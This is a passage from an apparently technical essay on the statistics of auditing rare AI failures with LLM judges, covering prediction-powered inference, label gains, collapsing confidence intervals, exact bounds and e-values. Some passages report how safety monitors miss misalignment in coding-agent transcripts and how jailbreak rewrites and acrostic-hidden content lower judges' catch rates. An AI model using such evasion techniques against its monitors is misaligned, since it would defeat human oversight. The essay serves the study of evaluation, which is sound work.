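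In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic for failures. They had OpenAI models write new answers in about 100,000 public conversations and used a language-model judge to estimate how often 19 kinds of undesirable behavior occurred. With that many answers, a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and a single observed case corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. But at a rate of 0.001%, a judge that wrongly flags one in 100,000 good answers would produce about as many false flags as there are real cases.

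The reviewers would also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly passed one failure in every few thousand answers, some of the judge's correct flags would look like false alarms. When OpenAI compared a factuality grader with human reviewers, the two agreed on 75% of claims. In the disagreements that were inspected, the grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the humans did. Factual claims may be harder to check than plainly unsafe answers, but even a few reviewer mistakes could distort a test for one false alarm in 2,000.

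The judge's flag rate can be used to check its false-alarm rate without human labels. Every false alarm is a flag, so the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than the share of all answers the judge flags, and a million verdicts measure that share closely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an automated estimate that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be marked as potential violations of the harassment policy. For coding agents, it reports a monitor's estimate of 0.01% for misalignment at the second-highest severity level. These classifiers must be flagging far fewer than 1% of good answers in those categories.

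That makes the 1% in the example pessimistic for a narrow, strict monitor. But a low flag rate does not guarantee a useful judge, because the failures may be rarer too, so an auditor would still need to know how many of the flags are right. If the true rate of severe misalignment were 0.01%, the plain estimate would beat human labels only if the judge's false-alarm rate were below about one in 10,000. OpenAI also warns that its estimates from representative prompts sometimes have significant biases.

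### Why benchmark error rates may not carry over

Safety benchmarks include far more failures than ordinary use produces, because otherwise they would contain too few to measure a judge's catch rate. For *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 37,660 answers from four models to risky questions in Chinese. On the 538 plain versions of the questions, 0.93% to 3.35% of each model's answers were unsafe, or about 39 answers across all four models. On versions rewritten to evade the models' safeguards, the unsafe share was 11.68% to 30.05%. Their main comparison of seven automated judges uses the rewritten questions.

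The type of failure affected the catch rate there. Two of the rewriting methods hid the harmful content in acrostics, and both lowered the catch rates of all seven judges. The reference labels came only partly from humans. Where three strong models agreed on a label, experts inspected a random 20% of cases, so a failure that all three models missed would usually have gone undetected.

False-alarm rates can shift too. Yang and colleagues point out that theirs covers safe answers to risky questions, not ordinary requests. Annotators in *SARSteer* found that the judge often flagged safe answers because of their topic. Most everyday conversations have harmless topics, so a judge with this weakness would probably have a lower false-alarm rate on them than the 13.7% measured on that sample.

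*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that most pre-release safety evaluations cover too little and use unrepresentative prompts, and it estimates failure rates from simulated deployments instead. A more representative set of answers would give a better estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. It would improve the estimate of the catch rate less, because at one failure in a thousand, even 20,000 random answers would contain only about 20 failures.

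OpenAI's tests of its coding-agent monitor show how much the catch rate can vary. The monitor caught 100.0% and 99.1% of cases on two benchmarks, 97.6% on real internal transcripts that people had rated at the second-highest severity level, and 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. The 97.6% figure comes from only 21 transcripts, each classified ten times. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the exact upper limit on its miss rate would be about 13%.

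To simulate unanticipated misalignment, OpenAI removed the description of each case's category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it still rated 95% of them either severe or one level below. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated severe. Flagging the lower level too would catch most of the missed cases, but it would also produce more false alarms.

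If the judge raised no false alarms, a drop in its catch rate from 97.6% to 50% would lower the ceiling on the gain from about 42 to 2. With a 1% false-alarm rate and one failure in a thousand, the same drop would lower the ceiling only from about 1.09 to 1.02, because the false alarms have already removed nearly all of the gain.

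## The MMLU and MT-Bench study of how many human labels a judge can save

No method can beat the tuned estimate in large samples when the verdicts are yes-or-no. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that no unbiased method can beat it in small samples either. They also worked out how large the gain can be when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, and computed the possible gains on real benchmarks. These were mainly MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers.

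### Why no other estimate does better

By Theorem 5 of the paper, no unbiased estimate that an auditor could compute from n answers with both human and judge labels and N answers with only judge labels has a lower variance than the tuned estimate at its best weight. The label gain therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), however many judge labels the auditor collects.

The proof treats the audit as a problem with three unknowns: the failure rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. An answer labelled by both a human and the judge provides information about each of them, but a verdict from the judge alone provides information only about the flag rate, which depends on all three. The Cramér–Rao bound uses this information to set a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. Dorner and colleagues calculated that minimum with computer algebra and found that it equals the variance of the tuned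 estimate.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, which fits all three rates at once, does no better than the tuned estimate in large samples.

The theorem doesn't cover estimates that use the content of the prompts, or ones that accept some bias in return for lower variance, as Bayesian methods usually do. But Bayesian methods still depend on the judge's quality. *The RAT* (2026) applies a Bayesian model to systems that look up documents before answering, and tests whether automated verdicts improve on 200 human-annotated samples. Its judges had high false-positive rates, and even a large number of their labels could not replace a modest amount of human annotation.

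### Why a gain above 2 needs a judge more accurate than the model

The agreement rate is the share of answers on which human and judge labels match. By Theorem 6, if this rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's success rate, 1 − θ, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The label gain is therefore at most 2.

The proof also identifies the best judge allowed by this condition. This judge catches every failure and raises one false alarm per failure, so half its flags are correct. Its gain is twice the success rate, or 1.6 for a model that succeeds 80% of the time and 1.998 for one that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

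In the appendix, Dorner and colleagues extend the result to better judges. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the gain is at most 2/ε. The gain could be up to 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, and up to 20 for one that makes a tenth as many.

This standard is very hard to meet when failures are rare. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time, the gain can exceed 2 only if the judge is wrong on fewer than one answer in a thousand. The authors had in mind frontier models that are more capable than their judges, but the condition depends only on the two error rates. A judge could be far more capable than the model, and the gain still couldn't exceed 2 if the judge erred on 0.5% of answers.

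The approximation ρ² ≈ catch rate × precision gives a tighter limit when failures are rare. For a fixed number of mistakes, ρ² is highest when all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so that it catches every failure. With ε false alarms per failure, precision is 1/(1 + ε), so the gain is at most about 1 + 1/ε. This limit also applies when ε is above 1. The table applies both limits to a million answers containing 1,000 failures.

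| Judge's mistakes per million | Agreement rate | Limit from Dorner and colleagues | Gain if all mistakes are false alarms | Gain if all mistakes are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 2 | 1.1 | not possible |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 | 99.95% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 20 | 11 | 10 |

One miss reduces the prediction-powered gain more than one false alarm does. False alarms accounted for most of the loss in the previous section only because they were far more common, with 9,990 in a million answers against 500 misses.

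Pooling several judges may not get an auditor to the required accuracy. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested pooling on language-inference questions that many people had labelled. Their 32 models tended to make the same mistakes, and by a measure based on right and wrong answers, the whole panel was worth only about two independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would have helped little.

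### What a high agreement rate hides

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. When failures are rare, almost any judge agrees with people almost all the time, because both pass nearly every answer. The next table compares four judges at θ = 0.001, with 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts. It includes Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| Judge | Agreement rate | Cohen's κ | Label gain |
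|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 99.90% | 0 | 1 |
| Catches half of failures, flags 1% of good answers | 98.95% | 0.09 | 1.024 |
| Catches half of failures, no false alarms | 99.95% | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Catches all failures, flags 0.1% of good answers | 99.90% | 0.67 | 2.0 |

The first and last judges have the same agreement rate, but one is useless and the other is as useful as 2,000 extra human labels. The second judge agrees with people on about 99% of answers, yet its million verdicts improve the label gain by only 2.4%.

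Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, there is a case in which the judge provides no gain. In their proof, the judge flags answers at random, at the same rate as the model fails. In the running example, it would flag one answer in a thousand and agree with people 99.8% of the time. Its average verdict would equal the true failure rate, but the auditors could not know that without checking, and checking the judge's bias would take as many human labels as measuring the failure rate directly.

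A judge with a high agreement rate can also have a large bias relative to the failure rate. At 99.9% agreement, the judge's average can be wrong by up to 0.001 in either direction. That error hardly matters for a model that fails 20% of the time, but for one that fails 0.1% of the time, the judge's estimate could be zero or twice the true rate.

The study suggests balanced agreement as an alternative. This is the balanced accuracy from the previous section under another name. The study shows that it sets lower and upper limits on ρ², but for rare failures these limits are too far apart to be useful. The second judge in the table has a balanced agreement of 74.5%, which is compatible with any gain from about 1.001 to 1.96. The third has 75%, and its gain is 2.

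Cohen's κ does much better in the table, and Arawjo also found it the most trustworthy of the agreement measures tested on yes-or-no data. But in one of Arawjo's simulated cases with a κ of 0.81, significance tests on the uncorrected verdicts had a false-positive rate of about 37%. Arawjo asks researchers to report ρ² itself, because the gain depends directly on it. But if an audit's human labels included about two failures, any estimate of ρ² or κ would be very rough.

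### Gains on models from 2023 and 2024

Dorner and colleagues took leading models' published answers to MMLU and used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. Each judge answered the questions itself, and a tested model's answer counted as right if it matched the judge's. The judge missed a failure when both chose the same wrong option, and raised a false alarm when only the judge was wrong. They then used the real answer key to calculate ρ² and converted it into the largest possible gain.

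The gain stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below 2, even when a stronger model graded a somewhat weaker one. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 70B answered 79%, so failures were more than a hundred times as common here as in the running example.

One reason the gains are so small is that the judge and the tested model can make the same mistakes. Dorner and colleagues analyze an extreme case with two possible answers, in which the model is right whenever the judge is right. Whenever the model fails, the judge has therefore chosen the same wrong answer and misses the failure. The gain is at most 1.125, and it comes from giving the judge's flags a negative weight.

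For MT-Bench, the authors compared GPT-4's preferences with the majority vote of experts on answers from six models, including GPT-4 itself and Llama 13B. They left out ties and follow-up questions. The possible gain approached 2 for some models but never reached it. This fits the 85% agreement rate reported for the benchmark, which would give ρ² = 0.49 and a gain of 1.96 in an evenly matched contest with equal errors in both directions. When failures are rare, even much higher agreement can produce a much smaller gain, as the second judge in the table above shows. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below 2 even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

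A judge's confidence can be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. To test this, the study scored each tested model's answer by the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to it among the four MMLU options. The gain rose for every tested model but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

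All these figures are upper limits calculated from correlations. Gains in practice can be somewhat lower, partly because the number of verdicts is finite. In Arawjo's simulations, judges with ρ² = 0.4 gave an average gain of 1.57, below the formula's limit of 1.67.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

The gain is still limited when newer models predict human preferences. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to predict people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-5.2 did best on comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it matched 82% of the votes for Claude and 64% of the votes against it. At a win rate of 50%, that allows a gain of about 1.28. For Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B, the figures were 64% and 50%, and the gain would be only 1.02. These rates are imprecise because each comes from about 40 to 50 comparisons.

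GPT-5.2 had a higher agreement rate in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), matching 68.34% of human preferences. If wins and losses were equally common and the judge erred equally often on both, the gain would still be at most a factor of about 1.16.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena. They used the Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates the judge's error rates from human labels and then solves for the true rate. None of the corrected judges beat human labels alone, although the stronger ones came closer.

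That result is less bad than it sounds, because the correction is less efficient than the tuned estimate. With unlimited verdicts and large samples, the correction's label gain is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), exactly 1 less than the tuned gain, so it breaks even with human labels when the tuned gain is 2. On this reading, all seven judges would have tuned gains below 2 on that benchmark. On AlpacaEval, which the authors consider an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels, so its tuned gain there would be above 2.

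Other tasks also seem to allow larger gains. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model judges with human annotators, and 36 of the judges correlated at 0.80 or higher with the human scores. If that correlation held for individual answers in an audit, ρ² would be at least 0.64 and the gain could reach 2.8 or more. But the human annotators had an average κ of only 0.80 with one another. An auditor who needs a judge that errs on fewer than one answer in a thousand would first need human labels at least that reliable.

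None of these four studies measured a failure as rare as one in a thousand, where the same judges would usually have lower correlations.

### When larger gains are possible

Dorner and colleagues name several ways around their limit. The first applies to tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform, or that have plenty of data for training a specialized judge. Some safety failures may fit this description. For example, it's probably easier to recognize that an answer contains instructions for a weapon than to train a model that never gives them. But the judge would have to make fewer mistakes than the model, which may be hard even on an easy judging task if the model seldom fails.

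Another exception is testing a weaker model, which developers may want to use because it's cheaper. For example, if the model fails 10% of the time, a judge that catches every failure but is wrong on 2% of all answers gives a gain of about 5.4.

The limit of 2 also assumes that auditors choose the human-labelled answers uniformly at random. Sampling each group of answers separately can help if the judge is better than the model within some groups. Dorner and colleagues checked this by splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the possible gain stayed below 2 in every subject. The possible gain exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude graded GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B graded it. An auditor looking for rare failures could group answers by whether the judge flagged them rather than by subject.

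## An audit sample that happens to contain no missed failure

To report an interval, auditors must estimate the variance from the same 2,000 human labels they use for the estimate itself. With the judge that catches half of all failures and raises no false alarms (c = m = 0.5, f = 0), a sample of that size contains one missed failure on average, but about 37% of samples contain none. When a sample contains none, the human and the judge agree on every answer in it, so the judge appears to make no errors.

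### How the interval collapses

Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the standard interval from the plain estimate's variance, p(1 − p)/N + V/n, replacing V with the variance of the differences between human and judge labels in the labelled sample.

If the sample contains no missed failure, every difference is zero, and so is the estimate of V. The prediction-powered estimate is then the judge's flag rate, about 0.0005. Its standard error, 0.000022, reflects only the uncertainty from the million verdicts. The 95% interval runs from about 0.00046 to 0.00054, far below the true rate of 0.001.

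The next table gives the interval for each possible number of missed failures in the sample, assuming the judge flags the expected 500 of the million answers.

| Missed failures in the sample | Share of audits | Estimate | 95% interval | Contains the true rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0.0005 | 0.00046 to 0.00054 | No |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.0010 | 0.00002 to 0.00198 | Yes |
| 2 | 18.4% | 0.0015 | 0.00011 to 0.00289 | Yes |
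| 3 | 6.1% | 0.0020 | 0.00030 to 0.00370 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.0025 | 0.00054 to 0.00446 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.0030 | 0.00081 to 0.00519 | Yes |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 0.0035 or more | starts at 0.0011 or higher | No |

The rows marked "Yes" add up to a coverage of about 63%, but the interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Almost all the errors are in the dangerous direction, with the whole interval below the true rate. This happens in nearly 37% of audits, while the whole interval lies above the true rate in fewer than one audit in a thousand.

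The wrong intervals also look the most precise. An audit whose sample contains no missed failure gives an interval about 22 times narrower than an audit whose sample contains one. A developer who tried several judges and kept the one with the narrowest interval would therefore favor judges whose missed failures happened not to be sampled.

Tuning does not prevent the collapse. When the sample contains caught failures but no missed ones, human and judge labels match perfectly, so the tuning formula gives the judge almost full weight.

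### Why the judge makes coverage worse

The human-only normal interval fails in the same way, but less often. It collapses to zero width when the sample contains no failures, which happens in about 14% of audits. It also fails in the very rare case that the sample contains eight or more failures. Its coverage is therefore about 86%, well short of 95% but much better than 63%.

The difference arises because the two intervals depend on different numbers of events. The human-only interval depends on all the failures in the sample, of which we expect nθ, or 2. With so many verdicts, the uncertainty in the plain estimate comes almost entirely from the missed failures, of which we expect nθm, or 1. Removing the caught failures from the calculation reduces the variance, but it also leaves fewer events from which to estimate that variance.

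The chance that n labelled answers contain no missed failure is:

(1 − θm)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nθm)

When planning an audit, auditors can use this formula to check how likely a collapse is for a plausible failure rate and miss rate. The next table applies it to judges with no false alarms, with θ = 0.001, 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts.

| Method | Expected events in the sample | Chance of none | Coverage of the normal interval |
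|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2 | 14% | 86% |
| Judge with a catch rate of 20% | 1.6 | 20% | 80% |
| Judge with a catch rate of 50% | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| Judge with a catch rate of 80% | 0.4 | 67% | 33% |

Judges lower in the table are better, but their intervals are less reliable. The judge that catches 80% of failures has a label gain of about 5, but two-thirds of its audits would produce an interval that excludes the true rate.

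An even better judge can recover some coverage, but only because the failures it still misses are few compared with the noise in its verdicts. With a catch rate of 95%, about 90% of samples contain no missed failure. The missed part of the failure rate is only 0.00005, and the uncertainty from a million verdicts is often wide enough to include it, so coverage is about 67%. Collecting ten million verdicts instead would make the reported interval worse, because the collapsed interval would narrow and coverage would fall to about 10%.

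More human labels help, but slowly. With 7,000 labels, the sample for the judge with a 50% catch rate would contain 3.5 missed failures on average, and only 3% of audits would contain none. But another 11% would contain exactly one, and their intervals would end at about 0.0009, just below the true rate, so coverage would be about 86%. It therefore isn't enough to discard the normal interval only when the human and judge agree on every answer. Even with 20,000 labels and ten expected missed failures, coverage would be only about 93%.

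If the judge also raised false alarms at the 1% rate considered earlier, the estimated variance would almost never be zero and coverage would be close to 95%, but the interval would be much wider than with human labels alone. The collapse is a risk for judges that raise few false alarms, which are also the ones that can reduce the human labelling needed.

### What the theory promises and what small evaluations show

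The proofs behind the method guarantee the stated coverage only in the limit of large samples, so none of this contradicts them. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives a general proof that relies on the estimate following a bell curve in such samples. The paper's formula for the standard error also includes a term for the differences between true labels and predictions. An analyst estimates this term from the labelled sample, and the estimate is zero if the sample contains no differences.

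Bowyer and colleagues tested how well normal intervals work in ordinary evaluations without a judge. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set. At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing the data at random, were also too narrow.

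The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over accuracies that were mostly far from 0 and 1, so it understates the shortfall when failures are rare. If a model failed once in a thousand answers, about 90% of samples of 100 would contain no failures, and the normal interval would contain the true rate only about 10% of the time.

According to the same study, the interval extends below zero if the observed rate is under 1/(1 + n/z²), where n is the number of labels and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 2,000 labels, that means fewer than four failures. Most of the human-only audits considered here would therefore either collapse to zero width or include negative rates.

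The study's title recommends avoiding the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. That rule is sensible for benchmarks on which models often fail, but an audit of rare failures can satisfy it and still have far too few events. The software that Arawjo built for these corrections has a cutoff with the same problem, since it only withholds statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. The audit passes easily with 2,000 labels, but it would need 30,000 to contain 15 missed failures on average.

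A bootstrap would not fix the interval either, because it only resamples the answers that people have already labelled. If those contain no missed failure, no resample will. Arawjo found most bootstrap intervals overconfident in small evaluations and advises strongly against them with fewer than 100 items.

### A bound that remains valid

An auditor who wants to make a safety claim mainly needs a trustworthy upper limit on the failure rate. One way to get it is to treat the caught and missed failures separately. Every caught failure is also a flag, so the caught part of the failure rate cannot exceed the flag rate p. Therefore:

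θ ≤ p + θm

The million verdicts give a precise estimate of p. The human reviewers can count missed failures directly in the 2,000 answers they labelled, so the exact binomial bound applies to θm.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the exact bound is valid. The true rate is above the limit only if the auditors see a count so low that it had less than a 5% chance, which by definition happens less than 5% of the time.

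With no missed failures in the sample, the exact upper limit on θm is 0.0015, and adding the flag rate gives an upper limit of 0.0020 on the failure rate. That limit rises to 0.0029 with one missed failure and 0.0036 with two. Averaged over all possible samples, it is about 0.0028. The exact upper limit from human labels alone averages about 0.0031, so using the judge lowers the average limit by about 9%.

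This calculation treats the flag rate as known. To allow for its small uncertainty, the auditors can split the permitted 5% chance of error between the flag rate and the missed failures, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in their finite-sample theorem. The split could be 0.1% for the flag rate and 4.9% for the missed failures. If each limit fails no more often than its share, both hold at least 95% of the time. This allowance adds about 0.00008 to the average bound, raising it to 0.0029, only about 6% below the human-only bound. The allowance would shrink with more verdicts.

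If the labelled sample contains at least one caught failure, the human-only count is higher, and the combined bound is lower than the human-only bound. But about 37% of samples contain no caught failure, and in those the combined bound is higher by roughly the flag rate. The auditors have to choose between the two bounds before seeing the labels, because always reporting the lower one would push the error rate above the permitted 5%.

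Both bounds are very conservative in this example. Human labels alone give a limit of 0.0015 even when the sample contains no failures, so neither bound falls below the true rate of 0.001 unless there is an extremely unlikely error in the flag rate. The bounds are this conservative because their guarantee must also hold for less favorable failure rates.

A better judge would not lower the bound much. With a catch rate of 80%, the average bound before the allowance would be about 0.0026. A judge that caught every failure would lower it only to 0.0025, 19% below the human-only bound, although its label gain in large samples would be very large. The auditors would see that the judge missed no failures in 2,000 answers, but they couldn't rule out that it missed up to 1.5 failures per thousand answers.

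If the judge had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the flag rate would be about 0.0105. That alone is more than three times the average human-only bound, so this form of the bound would be looser than not using the judge.

### Why more verdicts cannot remove the remaining uncertainty

A cleverer formula cannot remove the need to allow for hidden failures. A comparison between two possible worlds shows why.

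In the first world, the model never fails and the judge never flags anything. In the second, the model fails at some rate ε, but the judge misses every failure and so still flags nothing. The judge's verdicts are identical in the two worlds, no matter how many answers it judges. The data can differ only if a failure appears among the n answers that people label.

In the first world, the auditors always see the same thing: no failures and no flags. Let U be the upper limit that their method gives for that result. In the second world, they see exactly the same data with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and their method again gives U. If U were below ε, it would be wrong with at least that probability. A 95% limit can be wrong at most 5% of the time, so U must be at least as large as every ε for which:

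(1 − ε)ⁿ > 0.05

The smallest value that satisfies this condition is U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact bound for zero failures, which the rule of three approximates as 3/n. With 2,000 human labels, the bound is about 0.0015. It does not depend on the number of verdicts N, so collecting more verdicts cannot lower it.

The argument also applies to approximate methods that seem to do better, such as the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for ordinary benchmarks. With no failures in 2,000 answers, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit is about 0.00135, which is below the minimum. If the true rate were just above 0.00135, 6.7% of samples would contain no failures, and the limit would be too low for each of them.

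The minimum applies to methods that work for every possible judge, including one that misses every failure. If the auditors knew that the judge caught at least half of all failures, they could exclude the second world. They could then conclude from a million verdicts without a flag, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about six in a million. But they would have to learn the judge's catch rate from other labelled failures, and the benefit of the million verdicts would depend on how closely those failures resembled the ones the model produces.

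### What other finite-sample intervals cost

Several intervals that are valid at any sample size can replace the normal approximation in prediction-powered inference. When no label reveals a failure and the judge flags nothing, all of them must be at least about 3/n wide, and most are wider.

One family uses concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average can be from its expected value when every measurement lies within a known range. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives several upper limits of this type. The next table applies them to the rate of missed failures, with 2,000 labels and one-sided 95% confidence, and includes the normal approximation for comparison.

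| Method | Upper limit with no missed failures | Upper limit with one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 | 0.0013 |
| Exact binomial | 0.0015 | 0.0024 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.0015 | 0.0029 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0043 | 0.0062 |
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.0274 | 0.0279 |

The simple Hoeffding limit adds the same amount, √[ln(20)/(2n)], to any observed rate. That amount has to be large enough for an event that occurs half the time, so it is far larger than rare failures require. To get a limit of 0.0015 this way, auditors would need about 666,000 human labels with no missed failures among them.

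The empirical Bernstein limit uses the observed variance, so it is much lower when events are rare. Because the observed variance is only an estimate, the formula adds a fixed allowance of 7 ln(40)/[3(n − 1)]. When the observed variance is zero, the limit equals this allowance.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus limit takes the better of two sharper inequalities. It equals the exact bound when the sample contains no missed failures and is higher otherwise. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial bound when each measurement is 0 or 1, as it is when counting missed failures. The other inequalities are useful for measurements that can take intermediate values, such as a judge's confidence scores.

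### Intervals from betting

A newer approach, described in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022), tests each candidate value of an average with hypothetical bets. It starts with one unit of money and bets against the candidate on each new measurement. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair and the money has only a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore excludes any candidate for which the money reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval.

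Suppose an auditor wants to show that the rate of missed failures is below some value u, and bets that each labelled answer will not be a missed failure. At the largest permitted stake, each win multiplies the auditor's money by 1/(1 − u). After 2,000 straight wins, the money has grown at least 20-fold if u is at least 0.0015, which is also the exact bound.

But at that stake, a single missed failure loses all the auditor's money, and the auditor could then never exclude any higher rate, no matter how many good answers followed. With a smaller stake, the auditor keeps some money after a missed failure but makes less from each good answer. If the auditor always stakes half the maximum, 2,000 answers without a missed failure give a limit of about 0.0030, twice the exact bound.

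In simulations, betting intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals because bet sizes can adapt to the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore used them for the finite-sample version of prediction-powered inference. Their algorithm combines a betting interval for the judge's average with one for the difference between human and judge labels, and it caps each bet at half the maximum. If human and judge agree on all 2,000 labelled answers, the second interval contributes about 0.0030 to a 95% upper limit. Adding the flag rate gives a limit on the failure rate of about 0.0035, compared with 0.0020 from the exact bound.

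That algorithm works for any bounded measurement and for judges that make both kinds of error, but it is an inefficient way to count misses when they are the only errors.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, make betting intervals narrower by choosing each stake to imitate the best possible test for normally distributed data. Their interval is valid at every sample size, and its width approaches that of the normal interval as the sample grows, whereas earlier betting intervals stayed somewhat wider even in very large samples. In their simulations, a version with added randomization gave the narrowest intervals to date.

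This improvement matters most when the normal interval is already reliable. The new result compares interval widths for a fixed distribution as the number of measurements grows. An audit with one expected missed failure is far from that limit, and the minimum width from the two-worlds argument still applies. A developer could expect narrower intervals from the method when failures are common or the judge's scores are informative, but the method can't make up for missed failures that the sample doesn't contain.

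### Prediction-powered e-values

The methods above treat the human labels and the judge's verdicts as two separate samples. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) combines them in a single series of bets. The money in the betting game is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Under that hypothesis, the chance that it is 20 or more is at most 5%.

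The method first computes a bet for every answer from the judge's verdict. People then label a random subset of the answers, and the method corrects the bet for each labelled answer the judge got wrong. Because only a few answers are labelled, it divides each correction by the probability of labelling. The corrected bets have the same expected value as bets based on human labels for every answer, so the evidence is valid even with a poor judge.

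The method divides each correction by the labelling probability. In the running example, people label about 0.2% of all answers, so each correction is multiplied by about 500. A correction that large could make the money negative, which would invalidate the test. To prevent this, the labelling probability must be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest factors by which one bet can multiply the money. With 0.2% of answers labelled, the worst outcome of a bet can leave only about 0.2% less money than the best outcome.

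This limit on the stakes almost exactly cancels the benefit of having a million verdicts. Suppose the judge flags nothing and the reviewers find no failures. To show that the failure rate is below u, the auditor can stake at most about π, the probability of labelling. Each answer then multiplies the money by about 1 + πu. Over all N + n answers, that gives:

(1 + πu)^(N + n) ≈ exp[πu(N + n)] = exp(nu)

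The last step holds because π(N + n) is the number of human labels. The money reaches 20 when u is about 3/n. A larger N means more bets, but lowers π and makes each bet smaller in the same proportion.

When the judge flags 0.05% of answers and the sample contains no missed failure, the limit is about 0.0020, the same as the exact combined bound. A full stake would lose everything on the first missed failure. Half the stake would give a limit of about 0.0035 with no missed failures and 0.0042 with one, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0029 for the exact combined bound.

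Csillag and colleagues demonstrate the method on more favorable problems, such as estimating the prevalence of diabetes from health survey answers when medical diagnoses are available for only some of the people. They prove that the evidence grows almost as fast as with complete labels if the predictions are close enough to the truth and the labelling probability is well above its minimum. The first condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. In the audit, the judge is wrong on only 0.05% of answers, but it still makes half as many errors as there are failures.

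*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) constructs a different valid e-value by replacing each single prediction with a set of plausible values. The resulting test is nearly as powerful as one with complete labels if the sets are small and rarely wrong. This would be hard to achieve with a judge that misses half the failures. To allow for a hidden failure in every passed answer, the set for each of those answers would have to contain both possible labels, so it would provide no information.

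For many audits, the main advantage of e-values may be flexibility rather than narrower intervals. Auditors can check the evidence after every label and stop whenever they like without raising the risk of error. Repeating an ordinary test this way can raise that risk substantially. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common monitoring procedure that repeats a normal-approximation test after each new result. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

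Li also built a monitor from prediction-powered e-values, with a cheap judge scoring every answer and a stronger judge checking a random sample. Li treated the stronger judge's scores as the truth. In one test, quality fell slightly on a single topic, and the cheap judge could not detect the drop. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when the stronger judge checked 30% of answers. Monitors for separate topics detected the drop with the same number of checks.

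The pooled monitor was valid, but pooling diluted the strong judge's corrections from one topic too much for them to count as evidence. Monitoring each topic separately helped because the errors were concentrated in one topic and the strong judge reviewed enough of them there. In the audit, dividing the same 2,000 random labels by topic would still leave an average of only one missed failure across all topics.

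## Accounting audits with few errors

Accountants encountered the collapsing interval more than sixty years ago. A company's books record an amount for every customer account or item of stock, and most of the amounts are right. An auditor checks a sample of these amounts, often 100 or 200, to estimate how far the recorded total could be from the true one.

### The difference estimator

Auditors often estimate the true total by taking the recorded total and correcting it for the average error in the sample. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Divided by the number of accounts, it reads:

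estimated true average = (average recorded amount over all accounts) + (average of checked minus recorded amount in the sample)

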